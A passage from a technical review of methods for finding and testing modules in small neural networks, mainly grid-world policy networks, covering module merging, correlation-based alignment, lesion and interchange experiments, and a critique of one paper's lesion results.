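The grid-world paper prints a different formula, which in the same notation is $(2A - SF)/(S + F - 2A)$. This gives −18.7 for the chains and divides by zero when the groupings are identical. The paper's tables report values between 0.11 and 0.83, so the experiments presumably used the standard formula.

### Merging modules step by step

The merging stage starts with the modules that internal Louvain, the variant that sets the input neurons aside at first, finds in the weights. It scores them by adding their isolation (the average share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it) to their ARI with the activity-based modules:

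$$M = I + \text{ARI}$$

The algorithm calculates what $M$ would be after merging each pair of adjacent modules. If the best merge raises $M$, the algorithm makes it and repeats the process with the new modules. Otherwise it stops.

On the two chains, this repairs the error that Louvain makes:

| Weight-based modules | Isolation | ARI | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chains in halves | 0.67 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
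| One chain whole, one in halves | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Both chains whole | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The ARI also reveals when two of three completely separate modules have been wrongly merged, whereas isolation stays at 1. If each module is a chain of six neurons with its own signal, this merge lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.54.

The algorithm merges modules but never splits them or moves single neurons, so if Louvain starts with a group that mixes neurons from two modules, they stay mixed. The two parts of $M$ also have equal weight for no particular reason, so a merge that lowers the ARI by 0.10 is accepted if it raises isolation by 0.11.

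### The benchmark

Soligo and colleagues compared plain Louvain and internal Louvain, each with and without merging. They used ten seeds for each task and eight penalty strengths. The table gives the results at the strongest penalty, a factor of 0.15, for all three tasks together and for "go to key" alone.

| Method | Isolation, all tasks | ARI, all tasks | Isolation, go to key | ARI, go to key |
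|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Louvain | 0.803 | 0.383 | 0.707 | 0.145 |
| Internal Louvain | 0.822 | 0.489 | 0.762 | 0.494 |
| Plain Louvain, then merging | 0.953 | 0.721 | 0.837 | 0.287 |
| Internal Louvain, then merging (full method) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.652 |

Merging accounts for most of the improvement across all tasks. Averaged over the eight penalty strengths, adding it to plain Louvain raises isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 and the ARI from 0.31 to 0.65. The paper's text gives these gains as 16.8% and 33.7%, but they are percentage points, and the ARI more than doubles. Starting from internal Louvain rather than plain Louvain raises average isolation by another 0.02 and lowers the average ARI by 0.02.

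The internal variant matters more in "go to key", where the two movement modules share an input. Without this variant, the ARI after merging falls from 0.618 at a penalty factor of 0.03 to 0.287 at 0.15, probably because plain Louvain groups the shared input with neurons from both modules and merging can't separate them again. Isolation doesn't reveal this problem, since it rises from 0.744 to 0.837 over the same range.

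The full method generally does better as the penalty grows. Its ARI on "go to key" rises from 0.215 at the weakest penalty to 0.697 at a factor of 0.13, then falls to 0.652. Contrary to the text, the increase is not monotonic even in the three-task average, which falls slightly at the end, from 0.834 to 0.825.

With weak penalties, merging from plain Louvain gives a higher ARI than the full method. At a penalty factor of 0.03 on "go to key", it scores 0.618 and the full method scores 0.398. Soligo and colleagues still prefer the full method because they consider the ARI less reliable in these densely connected networks, where the activity-based modules are less distinct and sometimes have the same problem with shared inputs. This argument is reasonable, but it means the activity-based modules are a dependable reference only in networks that the penalty has already made fairly modular.

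The averages are also inconsistent if the three tasks count equally. An overall isolation of 0.949 and a "go to key" isolation of 0.820 would require the other two tasks to average 1.01, but isolation can't exceed 1. Either "go to key", the hardest task for these methods, has less than a third of the weight in the overall figures, or one of the tables contains an error. Comparisons between methods within a table are safer than the overall figures.

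### A method scored on what it maximises

Part of the gain over Louvain arises because the algorithm optimises the same measures that the benchmark uses. According to the project page of Soligo and colleagues, these are isolation and correlation alignment (the ARI). The algorithm merges modules only if doing so raises the sum of the two measures, so the final total can never be lower than the starting total. Plain Louvain maximises Q without using either measure.

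Soligo and colleagues compared isolation, the ARI and the return when they chose the pruning threshold, the offset in the connection cost and the point in training at which to introduce the penalty. High isolation and ARI scores are therefore relatively easy to reach on the benchmark's networks.

Adding merging to internal Louvain raised the averages of both measures at every penalty strength, although their sum could have risen even if one had fallen. High isolation doesn't guarantee a high ARI. With an offset of 1, connections between directly opposite neurons carry no penalty, and the networks had highly isolated modules whose ARI never exceeded 0.3.

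A useful control would merge adjacent modules at random until the same number remained as in the full method. This would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer, larger modules. It would still use the same two measures, so an independent check would also need neurons whose correct grouping is already known. For example, researchers could train one network to move horizontally and another to move vertically, join them with weak random connections, and count how many neurons the algorithm groups with the network they came from.

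The networks of Tomoda and colleagues could serve a similar purpose. Before training, they divided the neurons of a recurrent network into two equal groups. They then penalised the mutual information between the groups, which measures how much the activity of one reveals about the other. The network had to remember two independent bits. All 20 networks trained with the penalty and all 20 trained without it learned the task, but the groups came to specialise, each mainly in one bit, only with the penalty. The mean Q of the two known groups, calculated from the correlation matrix, was 0.30 with the penalty and −0.02 without it. A researcher could give the merging algorithm one of these networks without the group labels and see whether it recovers the groups. Q varied considerably between runs (its standard deviation was 0.15), so the networks with the clearest specialisation would make the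 best test cases.

Tomoda and colleagues also found that the groups' activity separated before their weights did. They suggest that functional specialisation probably drives the structural change. But their penalty acts directly on activity, so activity would probably change first anyway. A penalty on weights, like the one in the grid worlds, might produce the opposite order.

Interventions offer another independent check, because neither the merging stage nor the ARI uses their results.

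### Why neurons can be correlated without sharing a function

A perfect ARI would show that strongly connected neurons are also active together, but not that they do the same job. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, note that neuroscientists effectively use "functional" to describe brain networks based on correlations, which need not reflect any direct interaction. The same problem arises in genetics, where two genes on different chromosomes can be active together because both depend on temperature. Masuda and colleagues also don't expect functional and structural brain networks to match exactly, since the same anatomy supports many different states. A low ARI therefore doesn't prove that the weight-based modules are wrong.

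In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour determines which observations are used to calculate the correlation between neurons. Suppose an agent always starts three squares to the left of its goal and three below it, and alternates between moving right and moving up. It chooses its six moves at horizontal and vertical distances (dx, dy) of (3, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Over these steps, a neuron that tracks dx and another that tracks dy have a correlation of 0.85, even if they are not connected. If a researcher instead presented the same network with every combination of distances from 0 to 3 equally often, the correlation would be zero.

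Varying the starting position weakens this effect, but a trained agent still spends most of its time in the situations that its policy leads to. Choosing the observations by hand avoids the problem but risks including situations that the agent never meets, where its activity may be meaningless. Calculating the ARI on both sets would at least show how much the modules depend on the choice of observations.

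Correlations can also come from the environment. In the version of Pong that Soligo and colleagues used, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so neurons that track the paddle and neurons that track the ball tend to be active together. The trained agent relied heavily on the opponent's position, but new agents trained without that position in their observations performed only slightly worse. The correlation alone could not have shown which of the two positions an agent was using.

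The statistics of a task may shape the network itself as well as the measurement. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* (Dorrell et al.) gives conditions under which neural activity separates into modules, which depend on whether the task variables range independently of each other. If the goal in a grid world lay mostly along one diagonal, training might produce neurons that combine dx and dy, and choosing better observations afterwards would not remove them.

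Low correlation does not prove that neurons have separate functions either, because Pearson's coefficient measures only linear relationships. If dx is equally likely to be positive or negative, a neuron that tracks dx and another that tracks its absolute value have a correlation of zero, even though the first neuron's activity completely determines the second's.

### What drives a neuron and what it affects

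Even with ideal observations, correlation shows what neurons respond to but not how they affect the output. For example, two hidden neurons might both become active when a ball is one square to the right, but one lowers the logit for "right" while the other raises the logit for "up". Correlation would group them together, but someone who wants to know which part of the network controls vertical moves would have to separate them.

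Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity. They measured upstream similarity by how neurons' activities vary together and by how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the input. One of their downstream measures compares the neurons' effects on the outputs:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_k \sum_a \frac{\partial y_a}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_a}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

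where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activities of the neurons, $y_a$ are the outputs, and $k$ runs over the $K$ inputs in the dataset. Another uses second derivatives to measure how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the activity of the other. With and without normalisation, this made eight measures in all.

Lange and colleagues applied these measures to 249 small classifiers of handwritten digits, trained with different amounts of L1, L2 or dropout regularisation. For each measure, they grouped the 64 neurons in each hidden layer by maximising Q. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the downstream ones, but there was little agreement between the two families, although the researchers had expected broadly consistent groups from all the measures. The two families also disagreed in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced the disagreement only slightly.

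These were image classifiers, and it isn't clear that recognising digits has a modular solution. The gap could be smaller in a grid-world agent, where the horizontal coordinates matter mostly for horizontal moves. Lange and colleagues also found moderate agreement between some upstream and downstream measures under strong L1 penalties, which resemble the connection cost. But Soligo and colleagues find their activity-based modules using only correlation, an upstream measure, so the benchmark can't show whether the gap exists in their agents.

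Dropout raised Q more than L1 or L2 did, especially for the upstream measures. Lange and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their explanation is that dropout turns groups of neurons into near copies of each other, so that a copy can replace a neuron that is silenced. A high Q in a correlation graph can therefore come from redundancy, with little division of labour. They suggest the same effect may explain why *Clusterability in Neural Networks* found clearer clusters in the weights of networks trained with dropout.

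A downstream version of correlation alignment would be easy to calculate for a policy network, which has only a few logits. Researchers could group the hidden neurons by their effects on the logits and compute the ARI between these groups and the correlation-based groups. The last hidden layer would add little information, because a neuron's effect on the logits there is given by its outgoing weights, which are already in the weight graph. The earlier layer would better test whether neurons that respond to the same things also influence the same actions.

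## What a test of causal independence must show

Weights and activity can suggest which neurons form a module, but a test of independence has to interfere with the network. The usual experiment disables one module and checks what the agent can no longer do. If horizontal moves fail, the module clearly matters for them. Independence also requires that control of vertical moves stays the same, and showing that an ability is unchanged is harder than showing that one is lost. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained policy networks, and their arguments explain much of what a good test needs.

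### Separate modifiability

To show that each of two parts, A and B, can change without the other, Sternberg uses two manipulations, F and G, and a measure of each part, and looks for four results:

- F changes the measure of A.
- F doesn't change the measure of B.
- G changes the measure of B.
- G doesn't change the measure of A.

For a grid-world agent, F could disable the horizontal module and G the vertical one, and the measures could be the logits for the two pairs of moves. The first two results alone would be weak evidence, since the vertical measure might be too crude to register damage. If it recorded only whether the agent preferred "up" to "down", the gap between those logits could shrink from 2 to 0.1 without changing the measure. The third result shows that the vertical measure can register some damage. The fourth rules out a one-way dependence, where damage to the vertical module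 also disrupts the horizontal one. Sternberg suggests the term "partial modularity" for cases where only three of the four results hold.

When A passes information to B, Sternberg recommends measuring how B transforms its input. In a trained feed-forward network, even a randomly chosen group of neurons would pass this test, because the weights are fixed and the group computes the same function of its own inputs whatever happens elsewhere. A stricter test compares a module's outputs on the same observations, and a module can fail it.

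Sternberg also warns against concluding that nothing changed when noise in the data could be hiding a change. One remedy is the equivalence test, which drug researchers use to show that two drugs have nearly the same effect. They first decide how large a difference would matter, then must show that the true difference is smaller. This is straightforward with logits, which have no sampling noise on a given observation. Changing one logit by 0.04 changes the probability of its action by at most one percentage point, so 0.04 could serve as the threshold. Success rates are less precise. Even over 10,000 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point.

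A failed test is evidence only against the division the researchers tried. As Sternberg notes, experiments can demonstrate modularity but not its absence, because someone may later find manipulations that separate the parts.

### Double dissociations without modules

In neuropsychology, the classic evidence for modules is a double dissociation between two patients. It follows the same logic as Sternberg's four results but applies it to whole tasks, each of which may depend on many parts. Sternberg illustrates the difference with sleep deprivation. Performance dropped in so many tasks that comparisons between them suggested sleep deprivation impairs all thinking, but experiments that separated the stages within a single task pointed to perception alone. Both findings make sense if every task involves some perception. Similarly, disabling the neurons that read the goal's position would damage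 every kind of move, although their function is quite specific.

Double dissociations can also arise in networks that have no modules. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a network that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and damage to another mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections that helped the network settle on a meaning. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but to different degrees. Random damage to the same set could also produce either pattern, so a researcher who looked at only one damaged network could draw the wrong conclusion.

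Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism. These were the two tails of a bell curve. With enough lesions, some will by chance hurt one function more and some the other.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defends a narrower version of the traditional inference. On this view, networks without modules produce only single dissociations once researchers exclude artefacts of small network size and confounds between the tasks. In very small networks, a single neuron can act as a module. A network without modules can also show a strong double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both affect how well a word survives damage. Bullinaria considers the conflict with Plaut's result largely a matter of terminology, but concedes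 that failing to find a counterexample can never be conclusive.

This defence offers little help with the grid-world agents, because their networks may have as few as 50 weights after pruning, and Bullinaria excludes small networks like these. If an agent seldom needed to move left during training, that move might also be more fragile than the others, even if the same neurons controlled all four.

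Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesions on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated a processor used in early home computers and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" as evidence of a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, and a particular game happens to need some of them.

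"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Researchers can approximate this in a policy network by examining the logits for one observation at a time instead of the result of a whole game. But a neuron that affects only the "up" logit on the chosen observations could still have a more general function that other observations would reveal.

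Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to discover the structure of the mind, but that particular lesion results can still count against particular theories. Both points seem to hold for policy networks too. The critics mainly object to inferring hidden structure from behaviour. In a policy network the structure is visible, and the claim to test is much more specific: certain neurons have no influence on certain logits.

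### Same states, two measures and a full table

To separate the direct effect of a lesion from the effect of the new situations it leads to, researchers can record observations while the intact agent plays and run both the intact and the damaged network on each one. They should repeat the comparison on observations from the damaged agent's episodes, because a connection between modules may matter only in situations the intact agent avoids.

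Researchers need to measure both logits and behaviour. Logits avoid the distortions of the softmax, but not every change in them matters, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't affect the agent's choices. The return can hide damage because a disoriented agent may still reach its goal by luck. Soligo and colleagues allow up to 100 steps per episode on a grid of at most 18 squares, which gives such an agent plenty of time to do so if it doesn't hit an obstacle first.

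Researchers should also report the effect of every module on every function, not only the effects they expected. The invented figures below show the percentage points of accuracy lost on horizontal and vertical choices in three networks.

| Network | Lesion | Horizontal loss | Vertical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent modules | Module A | 60 | 0 |
| | Module B | 0 | 60 |
| One-way influence | Module A | 60 | 30 |
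| | Module B | 0 | 60 |
| One shared pool of neurons | Small lesion | 30 | 10 |
| | Large lesion | 60 | 90 |

In the last network, both functions depend on the same neurons, but the lesions produce what looks like a double dissociation. The small lesion mainly affects horizontal choices and the large one mainly affects vertical choices. This happens because horizontal accuracy falls steadily with damage, while vertical accuracy holds up under light damage and then collapses. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. It is visible in the columns, where the large lesion impairs both functions more than the small one does. If the functions had separate modules, damage to each module should impair its own function more than damage to the other module does.

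Disabling input neurons in a lesion can make two modules appear to depend on each other when they only share an input. Soligo and colleagues describe the modules in the two obstacle tasks as fully independent at the strongest penalties. If that means no path leads from one module to the other's outputs, lesions are needed only to identify the modules' functions. In "go to key", however, internal Louvain has to assign the shared key input to one of the two modules, so disabling every neuron in that module would also deprive the other of the key's identity. Disabling only hidden neurons avoids this problem.

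### Random groups as controls

Removing any ten neurons from a small network will probably do some damage, so the damage from removing a module means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove a random group with the same number of neurons in each layer. In a pruned network, researchers may be able to test every such group instead of sampling. For example, if eight neurons survive in a layer and four belong to the module, there are only 70 possible groups of four to test.

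Hod and colleagues used such controls on image classifiers in 2021. They divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons, and then split the clusters by layer. For each group this produced, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They disabled each group by setting its weights to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost.

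They summarised the results in two ways. First, they ranked each real group against its 19 controls and converted the rank to a percentile $p$, where a low value means that the real group did unusually large damage. The Fisher statistic for $n$ groups is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

The first summary averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and rises if many of them rank near the top. The second summary compares the damage $x$ from a real group with the average damage $\mu$ from its controls, using $2x/(x+\mu)$, which equals 1 when the two are the same. The table shows the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

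| Network | Fisher statistic, accuracy lost | Effect measure, accuracy lost | Effect measure, differences between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small colour photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All five Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but only two networks have an average effect above 1. The clustering seems to find some unusually important groups, but a typical group is often less important than a random one. In the VGG network for small photographs, the average effect of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage of a random group.

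The last column compares the range of damage across image classes with the range after random lesions. If a cluster specialised in recognising cats, disabling it should impair recognition of cats much more than of trucks, and the measure should exceed 1. It is below 1 for all five networks, so the damage usually differed less between classes than after random lesions, and the clusters don't appear to specialise by class.

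Hod and colleagues found better evidence that neurons in a cluster respond to similar features. They used gradients to construct an image that excited a group of neurons as strongly as possible, and the real clusters often scored higher than random groups. The largest effects, up to 1.38, came from correlation-based clusters. This is partly expected, because neurons that already rise and fall together are easier to excite with a single image.

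Testing by class may miss real specialisation, as a smaller demonstration suggests. When the networks had to add two digits shown side by side, almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image. No class corresponds to "the left digit", so a table of damage by class would not show this specialisation. Researchers who study a policy network could miss specialisation in the same way if they list only its actions as possible functions.

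### What to put in place of a disabled module

Hod and colleagues disable a module by setting weights to zero, but there are other methods, and the choice can change how large the module's effect appears. Suppose a neuron's activity always lies between 4 and 6 during play, with a mean of 5. The "up" logit equals this activity minus 5. In the current state the activity is 6, so the logit is 1.

| Intervention | "Up" logit |
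|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Set the activity to zero | −5 |
| Set the activity to its mean | 0 |
| Resample the activity from other states | −1 to 1 |
| Set the outgoing weight to 100 | 595 |

Setting the neuron's activity to zero here pushes the logit far below any value it takes during play. The later parts of the network learned to work with the usual range of activity, so the lesion would partly measure how they respond to an input that never occurred in training. Using the neuron's mean activity instead removes the information it carries about the current state while keeping its average contribution.

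A neuron's mean activity can also be unnatural. A neuron that is always either 0 or 10 may have a mean of 5, a value it never takes. Resampling avoids this by copying activity from another recorded state, and repeating it with many states shows how much the result varies. All the neurons in a module should take their values from the same state, because their joint activity may otherwise be impossible. Even then, a module may receive activity from a state where the goal is far away while the rest of the network processes a state where the goal is adjacent.

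Extreme weights are better than natural values for finding an influence that rarely shows. They can make a module dominate the agent's choices, which reveals the moves it favours, or they can expose a very weak connection to another module. But an effect at a weight of 100 doesn't show that the connection matters at its trained weight of 0.01, so natural values are better for estimating the size of an influence.

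Other neurons can also compensate for a lesion without further training. Suppose the goal always lies to the right, neuron A has activity dx, and neuron B has activity max(0, dx − A). The "right" logit is A + B. While A works, B stays at zero. If A is set to zero, B rises to dx and the logit doesn't change. Disabling B alone has no effect either. Single lesions would therefore make both neurons look unimportant, although disabling both removes the signal.

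### Joint lesions and interactions

Disabling two modules together can reveal this kind of backup. If $\Delta_A$ is the change in performance after losing A, and $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_{AB}$ are the changes after losing B and both, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

In the backup example with dx = 2, performance is measured by the "right" logit. Losing either module alone doesn't change it, and losing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is −2. A negative interaction means losing both modules lowers performance by more than the two single losses added together. A positive interaction often means the modules are steps in the same process, because the first loss leaves little for the second to damage.

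But the interaction depends on how the measure combines the modules' contributions. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it gets both axes right. Losing either module halves its success rate, and the two effects are independent, so losing both reduces the rate from 100% to 25%. The changes are −50, −50 and −75 percentage points, which gives an interaction of +25 even though the modules don't affect each other. When contributions multiply, Sternberg compares proportional changes instead. Each lesion halves the success rate whether or not the other module works, so there is no interaction on this scale.

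Even this rule can fail when success is averaged over episodes. If half the episodes are so easy that neither lesion matters and half are so hard that either one causes failure, each single lesion halves the success rate, but the joint lesion also only halves it. Sternberg therefore also requires the contributions to be uncorrelated.

An interaction of zero doesn't prove independence either. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* points out that a single module can produce perfectly additive effects. For example, if two neurons add their activities of 1 and 2 to the "right" logit, removing them lowers it by 1 and 2 separately and by 3 together, so the interaction is zero even though the neurons do the same job. The remedy is again to use more than one measure. For a policy network, this means checking that disabling the vertical module leaves the horizontal logits unchanged whether the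 horizontal module is intact or disabled.

### Shapley values

The number of combinations of intact and disabled modules doubles with each added module, from eight for three modules to more than a million for 20. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, summarise the results as one contribution per module. The calculation starts with every module disabled and restores them one at a time. A module's Shapley value is the average gain in performance from restoring it, taken over all possible orders. With many modules, researchers can estimate this average from a random sample of orders.

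Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of episodes with neither module, 30% with only A, 50% with only B and 90% with both. Restoring A first adds 20 points and restoring it second adds 40, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. For B the gains are 40 and 60, so its Shapley value is 50. The two values sum to the total gain of 80 points. If each module were instead scored by lesioning it alone, A would get 40 points and B 60, or 100 in total, because the 20 points that require both modules would be counted once for each.

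With two modules, the Shapley value simply splits the interaction equally between them. It therefore can't show whether they are independent:

| How A and B contribute | Success with only A | Success with only B | Interaction (points) | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | −100 | 50 |
| Both are necessary | 0% | 0% | +100 | 50 |

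In all three cases, the agent always succeeds with both modules and always fails with neither. Shapley values are useful for ranking modules by importance, but a test of independence also needs the separate results.

Aharonov, Keinan, Ruppin and their colleagues developed lesion analyses of this kind on agents with small networks produced by simulated evolution. In 2022, Fakhar and Hilgetag applied Shapley values to a small network that plays an arcade game. They compared single lesions with lesions of many elements at once and found that single lesions gave biased estimates of each element's contribution. Interactions between elements can therefore make single lesions misleading even in small networks.

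### Interchange interventions

Lesions show that a module matters, but they give only coarse evidence about what information it carries. Interchange interventions test a specific hypothesis about that information. They come from the study of causal abstraction, or when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. The researcher runs the network on two observations, copies a module's activity from the second run into the first, and checks whether the outputs change as the simple model predicts. Nainani's search for neurons that detect circles used the same copying operation.

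Suppose the hypothesis is that one module carries only the horizontal distance to the goal, dx, and another carries only the vertical distance, dy. In the first run (dx, dy) is (2, 1), and in the second it is (−3, −2). If the researcher copies the horizontal module's activity from the second run into the first, the network should behave as if (dx, dy) were (−3, 1). The logits for "left" and "right" should match those of the second run, while those for "up" and "down" should stay as they were in the first. If the preference for "up" weakens, the horizontal module also affects vertical moves.

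The horizontal half of this prediction can be trivial. If the copied neurons are the only ones connected to the "left" and "right" outputs, those logits must match the second run whatever the neurons represent. The vertical half does test independence. To learn what the module represents, the researcher can copy its activity between observations that differ in only one respect. If the module carries only dx, copying between observations that differ only in dy should change nothing.

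Researchers often score these experiments by the share of pairs for which the agent chooses the predicted action. With only four actions, many predictions will be right by chance, especially if the two observations lead to the same move. Pairs where the hypothesis predicts a change of action make a harder test. Comparing logits is stricter still, because a module that carried only the direction of the goal could produce the same moves as one that carried the exact distance.

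## Experiments that disable modules in trained agents

The axis modules of the grid-world agents are easy to see in drawings, and in the more strongly penalised networks each module's neurons also tend to be active together. To find out what the modules do, Soligo and colleagues altered the weights of one module at a time in three example networks and recorded the agents' behaviour over 10,000 episodes. Moves along the altered module's axis usually became rare. It is much less clear whether control of the other axes stayed the same, as it would if the modules were independent.

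### Negative saturation and negation

The first intervention, negative saturation, sets every weight in the module to −50. The second, negation, reverses the sign of each weight in the module without changing its magnitude.

Saturation works mainly through the last layer. If a hidden neuron with an activity of 0.2 feeds the "right" logit, a weight of −50 puts that logit at −10. An agent with two other actions, both with logits of zero, will then choose "right" about once in 44,000 moves. The module also contains the weights leading to "left", so both horizontal moves disappear.

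The effect also depends on the sign of the neuron's activity. If the activity were −0.2, the same weight would raise the logit to +10 and the agent would almost always move right. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs can't cause this problem, but setting the weights leading into them to −50 can make them output zero. The logit then depends only on its constant term and any connections from outside the module. A weight of −50 can therefore suppress an action, force it or just cut off its information, depending on the network and the observation.

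The effect of negating a module's weights depends on the number of layers and on the activation functions. Suppose dx, the horizontal distance to the goal, reaches the "right" logit through three weights of 1 with no nonlinear functions in between, so the logit equals dx. Reversing all three signs changes the logit to −dx, and the agent moves away from its goal. If there were only two weights, the reversals would cancel and the agent would behave as before. The grid-world networks have three layers of weights, so the signs don't cancel along a path that lies entirely inside a module. But a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs may block the reversed signal, and then the agent loses the information instead of acting on its opposite.

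### Which moves disappear

In the three-dimensional obstacle task, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves from 36.1% of all actions to 6.3%. In a two-dimensional network, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down moves from 51.0% to 2.4%. The results were weaker in a network trained with a small connection cost, where disabling the second module had a much smaller effect than disabling the first.

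The two large drops are real, but the intervention would produce similar drops in any network. For example, a policy network might compute all four logits from one shared pool of neurons and have no modules. A researcher could still draw a boundary around "up", "down" and a few of the hidden neurons that feed them, then set the enclosed weights to −50. Vertical moves would disappear as long as some of those neurons had positive activity. If the boundary enclosed "up" and "left" instead, the same experiment would seem to reveal a module for moving up and left.

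The experiment therefore confirms that the altered weights lead to the vertical actions, which the connections in the pruned network already show. It is weak evidence about what the hidden neurons compute. To test that, the researchers would have to alter only the parts of the module that come before the weights into the output neurons.

The drop in the share of vertical moves to 2.4% also suggests that the lesion actively suppressed those moves, rather than only removing information. In the earlier worked example, an agent with dx = 2 and dy = 1 lost its horizontal module, and both horizontal logits became zero. It still made 40% of its moves horizontally, because it chose left and right at random. An agent that had only lost track of the vertical distance to its goal would probably also keep making some vertical moves.

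In the weakly penalised network, altering the module made less difference than expected. A weight of −50 from an active neuron to an output should overwhelm the ordinary connections from the rest of the network, so probably few of the module's weights ran from active neurons to outputs. The detection method may have drawn the module's boundary in the wrong place, since its modules match the neurons' activity less well when the penalty is weak. Or the network may have had no separate second module to find. The result fits both explanations, but it does show that a poor division into modules can fail the lesion test.

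All of these figures describe individual networks. Ten thousand episodes are enough to measure one agent's behaviour precisely, but they do not show how much a lesion's effect varies between training runs. Soligo and colleagues trained ten seeds for each task, so they could have repeated the lesions on all of them without any new training.

### What the agent can still do

Soligo and colleagues conclude that when one module is disabled, the remaining modules can still make decisions. On their project page, they report that disabling a module does not increase the failure rate along the remaining axes, and they interpret this as evidence of high functional independence. An animation on the page shows an agent that can no longer move left or right but still avoids balls by moving up and down.

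The three-dimensional task shows why the choice of failure rate matters. The shares of forward and backward moves and the returns below come from the paper by Soligo and colleagues. The other rows are recalculated from the paper's tables.

| Three-dimensional obstacle task | Intact | Forward/backward module disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward moves, share of actions | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| Return | 0.77 | 0.40 |
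| Episodes that end in failure | 23% | 60% |
| Actions per episode | about 2.6 | about 25 |
| Failures per 100 actions | about 9 | about 2.4 |
| Forward and backward moves per episode | about 0.9 | about 1.6 |

Failures per episode more than doubled, but failures per action fell by almost three-quarters because the damaged agent's episodes lasted nearly ten times as long. An episode can end in failure only once, so a longer episode spreads that failure over more actions. An agent that moved back and forth between two safe squares until the 100-step limit would fail once per 100 actions. By this measure, it would be about nine times as reliable as the intact agent, although it would never reach the goal.

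Timeouts seem to count as failures in the paper's tables. Dividing the successes by the sum of successes and failures gives the return. An episode that times out earns nothing, so this calculation would not match the return if the tables left timeouts out.

Timeouts can't explain all the additional failures. The damaged agent's episodes average 25 actions and are limited to 100, so at most about a quarter of them can have timed out. So at least 35% failed in some other way, presumably by hitting a ball, compared with no more than 23% for the intact agent. The damaged agent collides in more of its episodes, but it also spends much longer among the balls.

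The agent still seems to have some ability to avoid obstacles, because it survives for 25 actions. If the three-dimensional task has three balls, as the two-dimensional one does, then at least 3 of the 17 other squares contain a ball. An agent that stepped onto one of those 17 squares at random each time would hit a ball after about six actions on average. This comparison is rough because it ignores walls and the geometry of the grid. Running an agent that moves at random would give a proper baseline.

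The lower return is also hard to interpret, because an agent that can't move forward or backward can't reach a goal in a different layer of the grid, even if its other two modules work perfectly. If goals and agents are placed at random, about half of the goals would be in a different layer on a two-layer grid, and about two-thirds on a three-layer grid. The agent could therefore fail 60% of the time even if its modules were completely independent, although it still makes a few forward and backward moves that could sometimes take it to the right layer.

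The paper's text gives a mean drop in return of 36%, but its table gives 40%. In the three-dimensional example, the return falls by 48%. With losses this large, an agent can hardly be said to keep its overall competence, but the figures don't separate the loss caused by the missing moves from the loss caused by interference with the other modules.

A fairer comparison would use only episodes where the goal starts in the agent's own layer. The intact agent can solve these without moving forward or backward, and so could the damaged agent if its other modules still worked. A drop in return on these episodes would be stronger evidence that the other modules were impaired. Some of the drop could still occur because the intact agent can dodge a ball by changing layer and the damaged agent can't. To remove this difference, the researchers could compare the damaged agent with an intact agent that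 is forbidden to move forward or backward but whose weights are unchanged.

### A shift in the balance of other moves

The change in balance between the two remaining axes is another clue. The three-dimensional agent made 2.0 times as many left and right moves as up and down moves before the lesion, and 1.3 times as many afterwards. These ratios are also recalculated from the paper's action frequencies.

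If the modules are causally independent, this ratio should stay exactly the same on any one observation, because it doesn't depend on the disabled module's logits, like the odds of "up" against "down" in the earlier worked example. A change from 2.0 to 1.3 on a single observation would prove that the disabled module affects at least one of the others.

But the reported frequencies are averages over whole episodes, and the two agents encounter different situations. The intact agent usually finishes within three moves, while the damaged agent may spend dozens of moves beside a goal it can't reach or in a corner avoiding balls. The balance between horizontal and vertical moves could easily be different in those situations.

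The average ratio can shift even if the situations are the same and the modules are completely independent. Suppose half of the observations call mainly for a forward or backward move and the other half never do. The invented figures below show the effect of a lesion that removes all forward and backward moves and changes nothing else.

| Observations | Forward/backward | Left/right | Up/down | Left/right to up/down |
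|---|---|---|---|---|
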